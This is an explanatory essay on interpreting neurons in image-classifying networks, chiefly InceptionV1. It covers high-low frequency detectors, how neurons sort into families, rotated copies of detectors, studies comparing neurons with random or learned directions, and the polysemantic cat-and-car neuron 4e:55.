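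Labels based on the strongest inputs can still be better than labels based on random ones. *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (2025) compared the two for models that process both images and text. Labels written from five of a neuron's 20 strongest samples scored between 0.16 and 0.24, and labels written from five random samples scored between 0.14 and 0.18. But the samples used for scoring also came from the strongest 20, so the comparison doesn't show which labels are better at lower activations.

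Recent papers still differ on whether to look beyond the strongest activations. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) takes examples from the bottom, middle and top of the range of activations that each concept produces in a neuron, and *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (2025) scores labels within a given range of activation. But one of the baseline methods in *Circuit Insights* (2025) draws its 15 examples from the 1,000 strongest, and *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) starts from strongly activating images, though it checks how far their activations exceed the neuron's median.

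The dataset also remains a problem. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026), which studies labels for directions found by sparse autoencoders, attributes most of the variation in the labels' scores to choices in the labeling procedure. The choice of text collection also determines which directions researchers can score, because a direction that never activates in a collection provides no examples to label.

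## High-low frequency detectors and the sorting of neurons into families

Fifteen neurons in mixed3a each respond when one side of their patch of the image is full of fine detail and the other side is smooth or blurred, like a sharp twig in front of an out-of-focus lawn. Fine detail has a high spatial frequency, so the researchers who found these neurons called them high-low frequency detectors. Someone who expects to find curve detectors may see curves where there are none, but this worry is weaker for high-low frequency detectors because the researchers had not expected to find them. Olah and colleagues used them as their example of a feature that isn't intuitive. Ludwig Schubert, Chelsea Voss and three colleagues later studied them in *High-Low Frequency Detectors*.

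Surprise rules out only one source of error, though. People can also invent a pattern after seeing the pictures, as some annotators did with random sentences in a study of BERT, so the label still needs tests that it could fail.

### Testing the label

The researchers used the diversity term to make several visualizations of 3a:136. The images varied, but each had a detailed side and a smooth side.

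The photographs that most excite 3a:136 often show a textured object in focus against a blurry background, such as the latticework of a microphone or the tiny feathers on a hummingbird's head. Others show the brushed metal of an MP3 player next to its shiny screen, or the text of a watermark. The researchers concluded that the neurons respond to a change in detail whether or not an object ends there.

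The researchers then drew patterns with fine waves on one side and broad waves on the other, rotated the patterns, and varied the ratio between the two frequencies. Each neuron responded only within a limited range of angles, and together the neurons covered the full circle. This test is the most convincing because a plain texture detector would have responded about the same at every angle.

The evidence is still weaker than for the curve detector 3b:379. The photographs come only from the top of the neuron's activation range, and nobody did a blind sort of images from the rest of it, so a second function at moderate activations could have gone unnoticed.

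### How the layer below produces them

The network could build such a neuron in at least two ways. The layer below, conv2d2, might already contain neurons that respond to changes in detail at particular angles, which mixed3a would then refine. Or conv2d2 might supply only general texture detectors, which each neuron in mixed3a combines in a different arrangement within its window.

The weights support the second account. Most of the large weights into 3a:110 come from two clusters of neurons, one that responds to fine textures and one that responds to smooth ones. One cluster excites 3a:110 on the left and inhibits it on the right, and the other does the reverse. The researchers found the same two clusters feeding into all the high-low frequency detectors, with the spatial pattern rotated to a different angle for each.

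To check that the clusters were real, the researchers used a form of non-negative matrix factorization (NMF), which approximates a large table of numbers by combining a few simpler patterns. For detector *k*, neuron *i* of conv2d2 and position (*x*, *y*) in the window, the approximation is

*W*<sub>k</sub>[*x*, *y*, *i*] ≈ *S*<sub>k,HF</sub>[*x*, *y*] × *c*<sub>HF</sub>[*i*] + *S*<sub>k,LF</sub>[*x*, *y*] × *c*<sub>LF</sub>[*i*]

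The lists *c*<sub>HF</sub> and *c*<sub>LF</sub> give how much each conv2d2 neuron contributes to a high-frequency factor and a low-frequency factor. They contain no negative numbers, and all the detectors use them. Only the spatial patterns *S*, which can be positive or negative, differ from one detector to the next.

This is a large simplification. Conv2d2 has 192 neurons and the window has nine positions, so six detectors have 6 × 192 × 9 = 10,368 weights. The two lists and twelve spatial patterns contain only 384 + 108 = 492 numbers. The article doesn't report how closely those numbers reproduce the weights.

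As an invented example of this arrangement, suppose a detector has only a left and a right position. The high-frequency factor has a weight of 1 on the left and −1 on the right, and the low-frequency factor has the opposite weights.

| Patch | High-frequency factor (left, right) | Low-frequency factor (left, right) | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detail on the left, blur on the right | 2, 0 | 0, 2 | 4 |
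| Blur on the left, detail on the right | 0, 2 | 2, 0 | −4 |
| Detail everywhere | 2, 2 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| Blur everywhere | 0, 0 | 2, 2 | 0 |

Only the first patch excites the detector, since ReLU turns −4 into 0.

The researchers tested the two factors with artificial patterns, each with a single frequency. The responses depended on the frequency and little on the angle, as they should if the account is correct. The high-frequency factor also responds slightly to bright greens and magentas, which may explain why those colors appear in the detectors' visualizations.

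### An explanation that already uses directions

Both factors are directions in activation space rather than single neurons. The high-frequency factor, for example, is a weighted sum of many conv2d2 neurons, with the largest coefficients being 0.93, 0.73, 0.66, 0.59 and 0.55. The researchers needed these two directions in conv2d2 to explain fifteen neurons in the layer above.

This fits the claim that features are directions, but it complicates a plan to explain the network neuron by neuron. Each neuron in a factor may respond to its own texture, but the high-low frequency detectors mostly use what those textures have in common. Conv2d2:181, for example, seems to detect a contrast between two textures, which would be useful for finding a change in detail. If 3a:70 used it for that purpose, the weights between them should form a solid positive stripe down the middle. Instead, 3a:70 uses it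 much like any other detector of fine texture, so an accurate label for conv2d2:181 would give the wrong idea of what it contributes here.

The network's design may have helped the researchers find such clean factors. A 1×1 convolution between the two layers combines the neurons of conv2d2 into a few weighted sums, some of which may approximate the factors. But the researchers found similar factors in networks without this step, so the design can't be the whole explanation.

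### How boundary detectors use them

The next layer, mixed3b, uses high-low frequency detectors mainly to find the boundaries of objects. The researchers ranked its neurons by the overall size of their weights from these detectors, and eight of the top 20 detect some kind of boundary. One of them, 3b:345, responds to vertical boundaries and also takes input from detectors of edges, color contrasts and the ends of lines. Some neurons are instead inhibited by a high-low frequency detector at a certain angle, which can help them respond to a region that continues without a break.

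Boundary detectors usually respond whichever side has the detail. 3b:345 has strong positive weights from neurons that respond to detail on the left and from those that respond to detail on the right. In the invented example, a mirror-image detector would have sums of −4, 4, 0 and 0 for the four patches. After ReLU, the two detectors output (4, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 4, 0, 0). Adding these gives (4, 4, 0, 0), which is positive for a boundary of either kind. If the network added the sums before ReLU, they would cancel to zero for every patch.

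*Visualizing Weights* describes this cancellation in the real network. The neuron conv2d2:89 strongly influences the detectors that feed 3b:345, but its influence seemed to cancel out when the researchers multiplied out the weights from conv2d2:89 to 3b:345 and ignored the ReLU in between. The boundary detector works because ReLU acts on each high-low frequency detector individually, which is a reason to treat those neurons separately in an explanation.

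### Other networks and animal brains

The researchers found similar detectors in three other image classifiers, AlexNet, InceptionV4 and ResNetV2-50, between 29% and 33% of the way through each network. Each detector was a single neuron, not a combination of neurons chosen to resemble the originals. A version of AlexNet trained on photographs of places also had some candidate detectors.

*Artiphysiology reveals visual preferences underlying V4-like blur selectivity* (Entezari and Bair, 2019) had already described such units in AlexNet, less than three months before *Zoom In*. Some neurons in a middle stage of the macaque visual system were known to respond best to slightly blurred shapes, so Entezari and Bair showed AlexNet 362 shapes at seven levels of blur to look for units that do the same. By their strict criterion, only seven of the 256 units in the second layer preferred blur, and one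 of those responded to a boundary between sharp and blurred regions.

The blur test was bound to miss most units of this kind, because blurring a shape raises the response from one half of the patch and lowers it from the other. So Entezari and Bair looked at the photographs that most excited and most inhibited each of the 256 units. They judged that 36 units, or 14%, mainly detect boundaries between sharp and blurred regions. The fifteen such neurons reported in InceptionV1 make up 6% of mixed3a, but both counts depend on what each team chose to include.

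High-low frequency detectors surprised the Distill group more than they might have surprised vision scientists. Entezari and Bair could relate them to existing research on boundaries marked by a change in texture, and predicted that such cells might exist in the brain. The two teams reached much the same description from different starting points, which is better evidence for the label than either team's surprise.

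A later study in mice gives the prediction some support. For *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026) recorded brain cells while mice viewed 5,100 photographs, then trained an artificial network to predict each cell's responses. They used this network to generate images that excite a cell but differ from each other as much as possible. When they showed the images to the mice, the cells responded at about 75% of the level produced by their single best image, close to the 85% the network had predicted.

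For many mouse cells, one part of the image could contain any piece of a certain texture, but the other part had to contain a fixed pattern. In about 77% of 1,200 cells, the texture part favored finer detail. Ding and colleagues write that this "closely parallels" high-low frequency detectors. The match is loose, because the smoother part must contain a particular pattern for a mouse cell, whereas the low-frequency factor responds to smoothness in general. Much of the evidence that the cells respond to object boundaries comes from the artificial network rather than the animals.

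### Sorting the first 1,056 neurons

Olah wanted to spend at least a little time thinking about every neuron in InceptionV1. The 2020 overview of early vision grew out of this project. It sorts all 1,056 neurons of the first five layers into families, based on their visualizations, photographs that excite them, and their weights.

| Layer | Neurons | Main families and examples |
|---|---|---|
| conv2d0 | 64 | Gabor filters (detectors of edges and stripes at one angle), contrasts between colors |
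| conv2d1 | 64 | Edges with less regard to exact position, color contrasts, coarse patterns |
| conv2d2 | 192 | Lines, tiny curves, corners, textures, one color surrounded by another |
| mixed3a | 256 | Curves, high-low frequency, color versus black and white, small circles, triangles |
| mixed3b | 480 | Object boundaries, curves, circles, spirals, fur, eyes, small heads |

Families become smaller and more numerous in later layers. According to Dynamically Typed, a newsletter that covered the overview in 2020, two families make up 85% of conv2d0. Line detectors make up about a quarter of conv2d2, and the high-low frequency family makes up 6% of mixed3a. The ten curve detectors make up 2% of mixed3b, which has more than a dozen families according to the newsletter.

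Even in the first layer, the Gabor filters and color detectors look messier than those in other networks, probably because training barely affected the early layers. A version of InceptionV1 trained with newer methods has cleaner ones. But the families still help explain how layers connect. Gabor filters nearly always come in pairs with opposite weights, so one responds where the other does not. Neurons in conv2d1 add the pair together and so respond to an edge whichever side is dark, much as boundary detectors do two layers after conv2d2.

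Mixed3b is the hardest of the five layers to sort. Many of its neurons are too complicated to describe as detectors of a simple shape or color but not specific enough to count as object detectors. Some seem to be on the way to detecting an animal's body part but also respond to many other things. The overview describes these neurons as frustrating and leaves them unexplained. They might be early stages of later detectors or mixtures of several unrelated features. They limit how widely the claim that the typical neuron is understandable applies, although Olah estimated that the group understood most of early vision.

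Olah and his co-authors presented the families in the overview as provisional. They suspected that some were real, but called many others "categories of convenience" or had little confidence in them. They had written or planned whole articles about some neurons and looked at many others for only a few minutes. They defended the sorting by comparing it to Mendeleev's periodic table and to the classification of species, both of which came before the theories that explained them. These precedents are a fair reason to publish a provisional list, but a neuron's place in a family is still often based on a first impression.

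### Automatic labels and the whiskers of 3b:372

A computer can also label neurons. MIT CSAIL's *Network Dissection* compares a neuron's responses with a large set of images in which people have marked the regions that show grass, sky, dogs and other concepts. It then gives the neuron the concept that matches best. The score is the intersection over union (IoU):

IoU = area that both the neuron and the concept cover / area that at least one of them covers

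Suppose a neuron responds strongly in 100 squares of a grid, grass covers 100 squares, and eight squares are in both groups. The intersection over union (IoU) is 8/192, or about 0.04. On a results page from MIT CSAIL, 0.04 is the threshold for matching a unit to a concept, and 110 of the 384 units in one layer of another network count as matched. The best grass detector on that page scores 0.12. A neuron can therefore be labeled with a concept that covers only a small part of the area where it responds.

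The 2020 overview compares its families with Network Dissection's labels for mixed3b. Many neurons that look like curve, boundary or eye detectors had weak matches to something else, often an object that such an early layer is unlikely to detect. For example, the best match for 3b:372 was "cat", but the neuron seems to detect whiskers that point to the left.

The two labels can both be right about the photographs, since whiskers usually come with a cat. They imply different responses to a drawing of whiskers alone, or to a photograph of a cat with its whiskers erased. The overview's interpretation is more plausible for the fifth layer, but it also comes from inspection, so someone would have to test such images to settle the matter. Network Dissection can only assign concepts from its list, which is a serious limit in early vision. Its advantage is that anyone who runs it gets the same labels,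 each with a score, while the overview's families have no scores.

### Rotated copies

Many families consist of the same detector in several versions. *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks* borrows a term from mathematics for this pattern. A function *f* is equivariant if

*f*(*g* · *x*) = *g* · *f*(*x*)

Here *x* is an image, *g* is a rotation, and *f* lists the activations of the family's neurons. The left side is the result of rotating the image and then reading the neurons, and the right side is the result of reading the neurons first and then moving each value along the list. If four curve detectors at 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees have activations of (5, 1, 0, 1), a quarter turn of the image should change them to (1, 5, 1, 0).

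Some features repeat before a full turn. A line looks the same after half a turn, and a crosshatched texture after a quarter. Other families vary in color, and in the middle layers many neurons come in mirrored pairs, such as detectors for dog snouts that point left and right. Color contrast detectors vary in both angle and hue, which interact, since swapping green and purple has the same effect as turning the detector by 180 degrees. Circle detectors come in many sizes, but usually in different layers, so they don't form a family under *Zoom In*'s definition, which covers a single layer.

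The weights follow the same pattern. If *a* is a neuron in one layer, *b* a neuron in the next and *T* a rotation that takes each neuron to its rotated copy, then

weight from *a* to *b* = weight from *T*(*a*) to *T*(*b*)

with the spatial pattern of the weights turned by the same angle. High-low frequency detectors are a simple case, because the two texture factors stay the same and only the pattern turns. Later layers can undo the dependence on angle. For example, a neuron that takes input from curve detectors all around a ring becomes a circle detector, which responds the same way however one turns the image.

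The copies are only approximate. Some families are missing copies, and one neuron may have a connection that the others in its family lack. Olah and his co-authors chose some of their examples for clean weights and even spacing, so the rest of the network may be less regular.

The researchers tested the idea by training a new network on ImageNet and forcing half of its neurons to have 16 rotated copies. The network classified photographs very badly, but in mixed3b it learned counterparts of InceptionV1's curve, boundary, divot and fur detectors. The evidence is in which detectors appeared, because the design guaranteed the rotated copies but did not require any neuron to detect parting fur. The researchers called this a successful prediction, although they identified the counterparts by eye.

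### The family as a rival to the neuron

The angle of a curve varies continuously, so there is nothing special about dividing it among ten neurons. Suppose that each of four idealized neurons has a preferred angle *p* of 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees and responds to a curve of strength *s* and angle *θ* as follows:

activation = *s* × max(0, cos(*θ* − *p*))

A curve of strength 10 at 30 degrees gives activations of about 8.7, 5, 0 and 0. The first two values determine both the strength, √(8.7² + 5²) ≈ 10, and the angle, whose tangent is 5/8.7. One value isn't enough, because the second neuron's activation would also be 5 for a curve of strength 5 at 90 degrees. Four neurons with preferred angles of 45, 135, 225 and 315 degrees would carry the same information. In this idealized case, the family represents the curve's strength and angle, but the choice of preferred angles for its members is arbitrary.

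Real detectors respond to a narrower range of angles and leave some gaps, so neither the calculation nor the swap would be exact. Comparing networks still supports the same conclusion, because the family recurs across them but a neuron for one particular angle does not. The angles that high-low frequency detectors prefer vary slightly between networks, while in each network the family covers the whole circle.

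Researchers have since tried to find families, or the variables behind them, without sorting neurons by hand. *Identifying and interpreting tuning dimensions in deep networks* (2020) looked for the main lines of variation in the activations of InceptionV1's first two layers and visualized points along them. Each line is the kind of continuous variable that a family samples.

Gorton (2024), in *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry*, extended this work in mixed3b. For each photograph, the method takes the 480 activations at one point and learns features that predict the activations at the same point in 32 versions of the photograph (16 rotations, each with a mirror image). It then measures how similar two features are after the rotation or reflection that best aligns them. On a map of these similarities, the features formed clusters that largely matched the families from 2020.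 The method also measured the features' symmetry automatically, showing that a line feature repeats after half a turn and a curve feature only after a full one.

This is useful support for the overview, because the method had no access to the overview's labels. But the similarity measure treats rotated copies as alike, so it was bound to group different orientations of the same detector. It is more informative that curves, lines and other kinds of feature formed separate clusters. Gorton reports that the families were less distinct with an ordinary sparse autoencoder, but that comparison used a measure that didn't account for rotation, which would by itself make the families harder to see. The clusters also consist of learned features, not neurons, and Gorton remarks that researchers no longer favor analyzing individual neurons.

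The problem remains when the unit is a learned direction instead of a neuron. A direction for curves at 30 degrees would be as partial a unit as a neuron for the same curves. In 2026, the interpretability company Goodfire argued that a group of directions from a sparse autoencoder can capture a whole curved structure, but no single direction can. In separate work on vision models, Goodfire divided activations into subspaces, each spanning several directions, and found that most concepts needed more than one dimension.

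There are also good reasons to keep the neuron as the unit of analysis. The network applies ReLU to each member of a family before combining them, and the boundary detectors show that the result depends on this. *Visualizing Weights* raises a similar objection to factors, which no longer line up with the activation functions. It adds that factorizing each neuron's weights separately describes every neuron in different terms, so researchers have to convert the factors back to neurons to see how the whole network fits together. Factors can be polysemantic too. One factor of a boundary detector's weights may combine detectors for both directions of change, which hides the structure researchers want to explain.

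Identifying a neuron also doesn't require deciding what belongs together, as defining a family does. The size of the curve family, for example, depends on how narrowly one defines a curve detector and on whether one counts the learned features in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*. And a description of a family can hide how one member differs from the rest. If nine detectors have the same weights and the tenth has an extra connection, a researcher who explains only the shared pattern will wrongly predict what the tenth does.

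Whether the family or the single neuron is the better unit therefore depends on the question. Researchers have to read the whole family to work out what mixed3b represents about a curve's angle, but they have to follow separate neurons through their ReLUs to work out how the next layer computes a boundary. Families can greatly reduce the work, since one description of a high-low frequency detector applies to all fifteen once the angle is changed. They help much less with the mixed3b neurons that are hard to describe simply, because a researcher who can't say what a neuron detects can't recognize a rotated copy of it by eye.

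## Are neurons more meaningful than other directions?

Explaining a layer neuron by neuron makes sense only if the neurons' directions are more meaningful than random ones and not much less meaningful than the best anyone could find. In experiments, neurons have usually been more meaningful than random directions but less meaningful than carefully chosen ones.

### What ReLU does to the axes

ReLU gives a mathematical reason to expect the neuron axes to be special. For example, if a layer's two neurons have pre-activations (1, −1), ReLU turns these into (1, 0), and rotating the result by 45 degrees gives (0.71, 0.71). Rotating first gives (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged. Because the order matters, a network that applied ReLU along rotated axes would compute something different.

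A layer without ReLU has no special axes. Let *W* be the weights into the layer, *V* the weights out of it, *Q* a rotation and *Q*<sup>−1</sup> the rotation that reverses it. For any input *x*,

*V Q*<sup>−1</sup> *Q W x* = *V W x*

so one could rotate all the layer's values, correct for this in the next set of weights, and get the same output. With ReLU in the middle, *V Q*<sup>−1</sup> ReLU(*Q W x*) usually differs from *V* ReLU(*W x*). Putting the neurons in a different order is still harmless, but pointing the axes somewhere new isn't. Researchers call axes that the computation singles out in this way a privileged basis.

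A privileged basis favors features that lie along the axes during training. Suppose feature A lies along (0.71, 0.71) and feature B along (0.71, −0.71), so neither lines up with a neuron. An image that contains only B, at a strength of 1, gives pre-activations of (0.71, −0.71), which ReLU turns into (0.71, 0). Measured along the two feature directions, the result is 0.5 of A and 0.5 of B, even though the image doesn't contain A. If A and B each had their own neuron, ReLU would keep B at 1 and A at 0.

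ReLU acts on each neuron separately, which makes meaningful axes possible but doesn't guarantee them. If a mixture of dog heads and car fronts lies along an axis, ReLU passes it on as cleanly as it would dog heads alone. A layer may also need more features than it has neurons, and confusing two features does little harm if they rarely matter at the same time. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features* (2023) notes that earlier explanations of meaningful neurons based on ReLU and similar operations were only anecdotal, and offers a more formal argument. It also describes hard-to-interpret neurons as ubiquitous, so the argument can't establish how many axes are meaningful.

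### Random directions by eye

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, argued that neurons weren't special at all. Earlier researchers had interpreted a neuron by looking at the images that excite it most. If *φ*(*x*) is the list of activations for image *x*, this means finding the images with the largest values of

*φ*(*x*) · *e*<sub>i</sub>

where *e*<sub>i</sub> has a 1 for neuron i and 0 for every other neuron. Szegedy and his co-authors replaced *e*<sub>i</sub> with a random list of weights and looked at the top images again.

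"Intriguing properties of neural networks" compared the images that most strongly activated single neurons with those that most strongly activated random directions. It used images from outside the training set, and tested AlexNet and a network that classifies handwritten digits. The top digits for one neuron shared a round stroke at the bottom, and those for one random direction shared a loop at the lower left. AlexNet's top photographs also seemed to belong together, both for neurons and for random directions. The researchers concluded that "the space, rather than the individual units" contains the meaningful information in a network's high layers.

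"Intriguing properties of neural networks" compared neurons with random directions by eye. It showed a few rows of images for each but didn't count how often either kind showed a pattern, so it could have missed even a large difference. The labels were also loose. Both a neuron and a random direction got labels with an "or", such as "upper round stroke, or lower straight stroke".

Random directions were also likely to pass this test. Bolukbasi and colleagues later found that in BERT, the sentences that most strongly activated random directions showed patterns about as often as those for neurons. The 2013 result shows that a coherent set of top images is weak evidence that a neuron is meaningful, but it doesn't show that neurons and random directions are equally meaningful over the rest of their activation range. The 2013 paper acknowledges that its method leaves that range unexplained.

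### Rotating a layer of AlexNet

MIT CSAIL's Network Dissection made it possible to score a layer by counting the different concepts that its neurons match. Its images are labeled with 1,197 concepts, from colors to whole scenes. A neuron's area was the 0.5% of positions where it was most active, and the neuron matched a concept if this area overlapped the concept's labeled area with an intersection over union (IoU) above 0.04.

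"Network Dissection" measured how well visual concepts matched each of the 256 neurons in the fifth convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained to recognize places. It then applied a random rotation to the layer's activation space and scored the 256 new axes in the same way. The number of concepts matched fell by 80%. If meaningful directions were everywhere, the new axes should have matched about as many concepts as the neurons did, though different ones. With partial rotations, the number fell further as the rotation increased.

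Rotating the layer's output didn't change the network's accuracy, because the next step could reverse the rotation. (In the two-neuron example, the rotation came before ReLU and did change the result.) The rotated axes carried the same information, divided up differently. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), a longer account of the method, concludes that a network's ability to classify doesn't make its axes interpretable.

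An idealized case shows why dividing the information differently lowers the scores. Suppose each neuron perfectly detects one concept, each concept covers 0.5% of all positions, and the concepts never overlap. If a direction adds up *n* neurons equally, its top 0.5% of positions will contain the strongest 1/*n* of each concept, so

IoU with each concept = (1/*n*) / (2 − 1/*n*) = 1 / (2*n* − 1)

The score is 1 for a single neuron, 0.33 for a mixture of two and 0.04 for a mixture of 13, which is too low to pass. A random direction gives some weight to all 256 neurons, but the weights are unequal, so a few rotated axes may still be weighted toward one concept heavily enough to pass.

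The 80% drop is good evidence that this layer's axes aren't arbitrary. If its concepts were unrelated to the axes, a random rotation wouldn't reduce the score on average. The exact figure depends on the scoring method, which counts distinct concepts, so ten axes that all detect grass add only one to the score.

Human raters accepted a written description as valid for 194 of the 256 neurons in the fifth layer and 126 of the 256 in the second. Among neurons with valid descriptions, they found Network Dissection's label descriptive for 71% in the fifth layer but only 37% in the first, where descriptions by people scored 82%. The method is therefore most trustworthy in the fifth layer, which the researchers rotated, and we would learn less from a similar test in early layers.

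### Hand-picked directions in InceptionV1

*Feature Visualization* discussed both results later in 2017. It reports, from experience with InceptionV1, that random directions "often seem interpretable, but at a lower rate" than neurons. This agrees with the rotation test, in which some directions were also still meaningful. But the article gives no rates. Its caption says that the random directions shown were hand-picked for interpretability, so the pictures show that such directions exist in InceptionV1 but not how common they are.

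In the article, the researchers also deliberately combined neurons. When they added a neuron for black and white to a neuron for mosaics, the visualization of the resulting direction was a black-and-white mosaic. They could predict this result because they already knew what both neurons detected. Without such knowledge, they wrote, they had "almost no clue how to select meaningful directions", and they weren't sure that particularly meaningful directions existed. That was a strong practical reason to study neurons in 2017, since random directions were a poor substitute and nobody had a reliable way to find better ones.

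### Combinations fitted to a concept

One way to find better directions is to use labels. Network Dissection looks for the single neuron that best matches a concept such as "dog". Fong and Vedaldi (2018) instead learned a weight for every neuron in a layer in *Net2Vec*, so that the weighted sum picks out the concept. They found that combinations of neurons encode concepts better than single neurons do.

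The best combination of neurons always fits the training images at least as well as the best single neuron, because single neurons are among the possible combinations. The number of neurons a good combination needs is therefore more informative than whether it fits better. *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions* (2023), which uses Net2Vec for comparison, reports that Fong and Vedaldi recommended 16 neurons as the best number for explaining object concepts. That is about 6% of a layer of 256 neurons, so representing an object well takes more than one neuron but not the whole layer.

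A fitted combination also depends on the labels the researchers choose. If they label dogs, they will get a direction that separates dogs from other things as well as possible, whether or not later layers use that direction. So Net2Vec is good evidence that information about a concept is spread over several neurons, but weaker evidence that the network uses their combination as a unit.

### Removing neurons

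One way to find out what the network uses is to remove parts of it and measure the effect. Morcos and colleagues removed single channels and found that the most class-selective ones mattered no more to overall accuracy than others. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, however, found large drops in accuracy on particular classes. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020) likewise links individual units to visual concepts that matter for recognizing particular kinds of scene.

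These experiments compare neurons with one another, so they can't show whether a neuron is a better unit than some other direction. To find out, researchers have to remove other directions too and compare the damage.

### Principal components of AlexNet

In a 2025 version of *Neuron-based explanations of neural networks sacrifice completeness and interpretability* (2020), Dey, Taylor and colleagues compared AlexNet's neurons with principal components. A layer's first principal component is the direction along which its activation vectors vary most, and each later component is the direction of greatest remaining variation perpendicular to the earlier ones. For example, if two neurons always have equal activations, the first component points halfway between their axes and captures all their variation, while each neuron captures half.

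In AlexNet's first fully connected layer, Dey and colleagues needed 42 components to account for 80% of the variation, compared with 2,782 neurons. The components could not have done worse than the neurons, because no equally large set of perpendicular directions can capture more variation. But the size of the gap means that many neurons in the layer vary together, so explaining them separately would involve a lot of repetition.

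For most layers, removing the components with the most variation reduced accuracy more than removing the neurons with the most variation. This shows that the network relies on those components. But each of them carries more of the layer's variation than any single neuron, so removing one deletes more of it.

The human study had 22 participants. For each direction, they saw two rows of images, one ordered from one end of the direction to the other and one shuffled, and had to choose the row with a coherent transition. On average, they did better with principal components in every layer, with the largest gaps in the second convolutional layer and the first two fully connected layers.

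This test is useful because it covers more than the top of the range. But it only measures whether something visibly changes along a direction, so a component that runs smoothly from dogs to cars would pass despite not having one meaning. The test may also favor directions with a lot of variation, because bigger changes are easier to put in order. Neurons might do better against components that capture the same amount of variation as they do.

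The same team's earlier paper, *Identifying and interpreting tuning dimensions in deep networks*, suggests that principal components aren't the natural units either. It lists seven properties that InceptionV1's first layer should represent, such as the angle of an edge or a contrast between orange and blue. Sixteen principal components revealed five of them. Independent component analysis, which looks for statistically independent directions that needn't be perpendicular, revealed all seven. The researchers judged by eye which properties they had found, and acknowledged the risk of seeing what they expected. They didn't compare either method with InceptionV1's neurons.

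### A larger human study

*Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2024) reports the most direct comparison. The March 2026 version has 481 participants, each of whom saw either neurons or learned directions. The study used Borowski and colleagues' two-photograph task, with photographs as the reference images, on the ImageNet classifiers ResNet50 and VGG16.

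The researchers chose a matching direction for each of 80 neurons per network. They took the 300 photographs that most excited the neuron, used NMF to break down the layer's activations on those photographs into ten directions, and kept the direction that was most often the strongest.

In the first experiment, participants could sometimes rule out an answer just from the objects in the contrast photographs, which produced the least activation. In the later experiments, the contrast photographs came from the same classes as the strongly activating photographs, or from related classes.

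| Experiment | Neurons | Learned directions |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, ordinary contrast photographs | 78.8% | 83.5% |
| ResNet50, matched contrast photographs | 76.2% | 85.1% |
| VGG16, matched contrast photographs | 77.1% | 81.5% |

Guessing gives 50%, so the neurons did quite well. Switching to learned directions still eliminated 19% to 37% of the mistakes. The learned directions were also easier to interpret in deeper layers, while neurons showed no significant trend with depth. By a measure of how sensitive the classification is to each direction, the learned ones mattered about as much as neurons in ResNet50 and slightly more in VGG16, so the gain didn't come from choosing directions that have little effect on the network's output.

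The comparison somewhat favors the learned directions. Each was the most common of ten patterns in photographs already chosen for one neuron, whereas the neuron had to represent everything it responds to. Colin and colleagues also think they only partly removed the shortcut through object classes. They leave testing directions learned from a whole layer, which a researcher would need to replace the neurons, for future work.

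They also measured how close the learned directions come to single neurons. For a direction *d* with *p* weights,

alignment = (√*p* − ‖*d*‖<sub>1</sub> / ‖*d*‖<sub>2</sub>) / (√*p* − 1)

Here ‖*d*‖<sub>1</sub> is the sum of the absolute values of the weights and ‖*d*‖<sub>2</sub> is the direction's Euclidean length. The score is 1 for a single neuron and 0 if all the weights are equal. The average score was 0.40 for ResNet50 and 0.45 for VGG16.

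In a layer of 256 neurons, a direction with equal weights on *m* neurons and zero elsewhere scores (16 − √*m*)/15. A score of 0.40 corresponds to 100 neurons, and 0.45 to about 86. Random positive weights drawn from half of a bell curve would score only about 0.2. So the learned directions are closer to single neurons than random ones would be, but still far from them. NMF tends to produce many small weights, which could account for some of the difference.

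### A favorable network

None of these human studies compares neurons with other directions in InceptionV1, and the rotation test used AlexNet. The results might underestimate how meaningful InceptionV1's neurons are, because the Circuits group chose that model partly for how meaningful its neurons seemed.

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel's 2023 study, which covers nine networks, 767 neurons and more than 130,000 human responses, supports that impression. None of the newer networks had neurons that people found easier to interpret than InceptionV1's, although the newer networks classify photographs more accurately. Modern networks are therefore probably harder to interpret neuron by neuron than InceptionV1.

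A network can have less readable neurons without having less readable features. In the study by Colin and colleagues, ResNet50 and VGG16 were about equal when judged by neurons, but ResNet50 was ahead, 85.1% to 81.5%, when judged by learned directions. An earlier automated version of the task, which scored only neurons, put VGG16 slightly ahead. ResNet50 may have equally clear features that are spread over more neurons, as its lower alignment score suggests. Part of InceptionV1's advantage might likewise come from how its features line up with neurons rather than from the features themselves.

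### How large the advantage is

Researchers have counted the difference in only one layer, AlexNet's fifth, where neurons matched about five times as many concepts as randomly rotated directions did. We can't simply apply that ratio to InceptionV1, where the only comparison is a 2017 remark that random directions seem interpretable less often than neurons.

Neurons have no advantage over carefully chosen directions on these tests. In the study by Colin and colleagues, they trailed by about 4 to 9 percentage points. The gap depends on the layer, the network and how researchers choose the other directions. It grew with depth, so the case for analyzing single neurons is probably stronger for the curve detectors in mixed3b than for the object detectors in mixed4e.

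A deficit of this size is a reason to look for other directions, but not to stop studying neurons. A trained network's neurons are the same for every researcher, whereas the learned directions a researcher finds can change with the method, the set of photographs and the number of directions chosen.

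## Neurons that respond to unrelated things: cats, cars and dogs

The best-known polysemantic neuron in InceptionV1 is 4e:55, which responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs.

### 4e:55 from 2017 to 2020

The neuron first appeared in *Feature Visualization*, which describes it as responding to two types of animal face and to car bodies. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert took such cases as a sign that neurons are "not necessarily the right semantic units" for understanding a network. They then examined combinations of neurons.

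Four months later, *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* used the word "poly-semantic" for neurons that respond to a mixture such as "cat" and "car", while discussing whether readers should trust the group's labels for neurons. The article suggested that researchers could show several different images for such a neuron, or rotate the axes so that each one mixes fewer things. Only the first option keeps the neuron as the unit of analysis, and it gives the neuron a longer label.

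By 2020, Olah and colleagues considered polysemantic neurons "a major challenge for the circuits agenda". Their description of neuron 4e:55 now included cat legs and no longer mentioned foxes.

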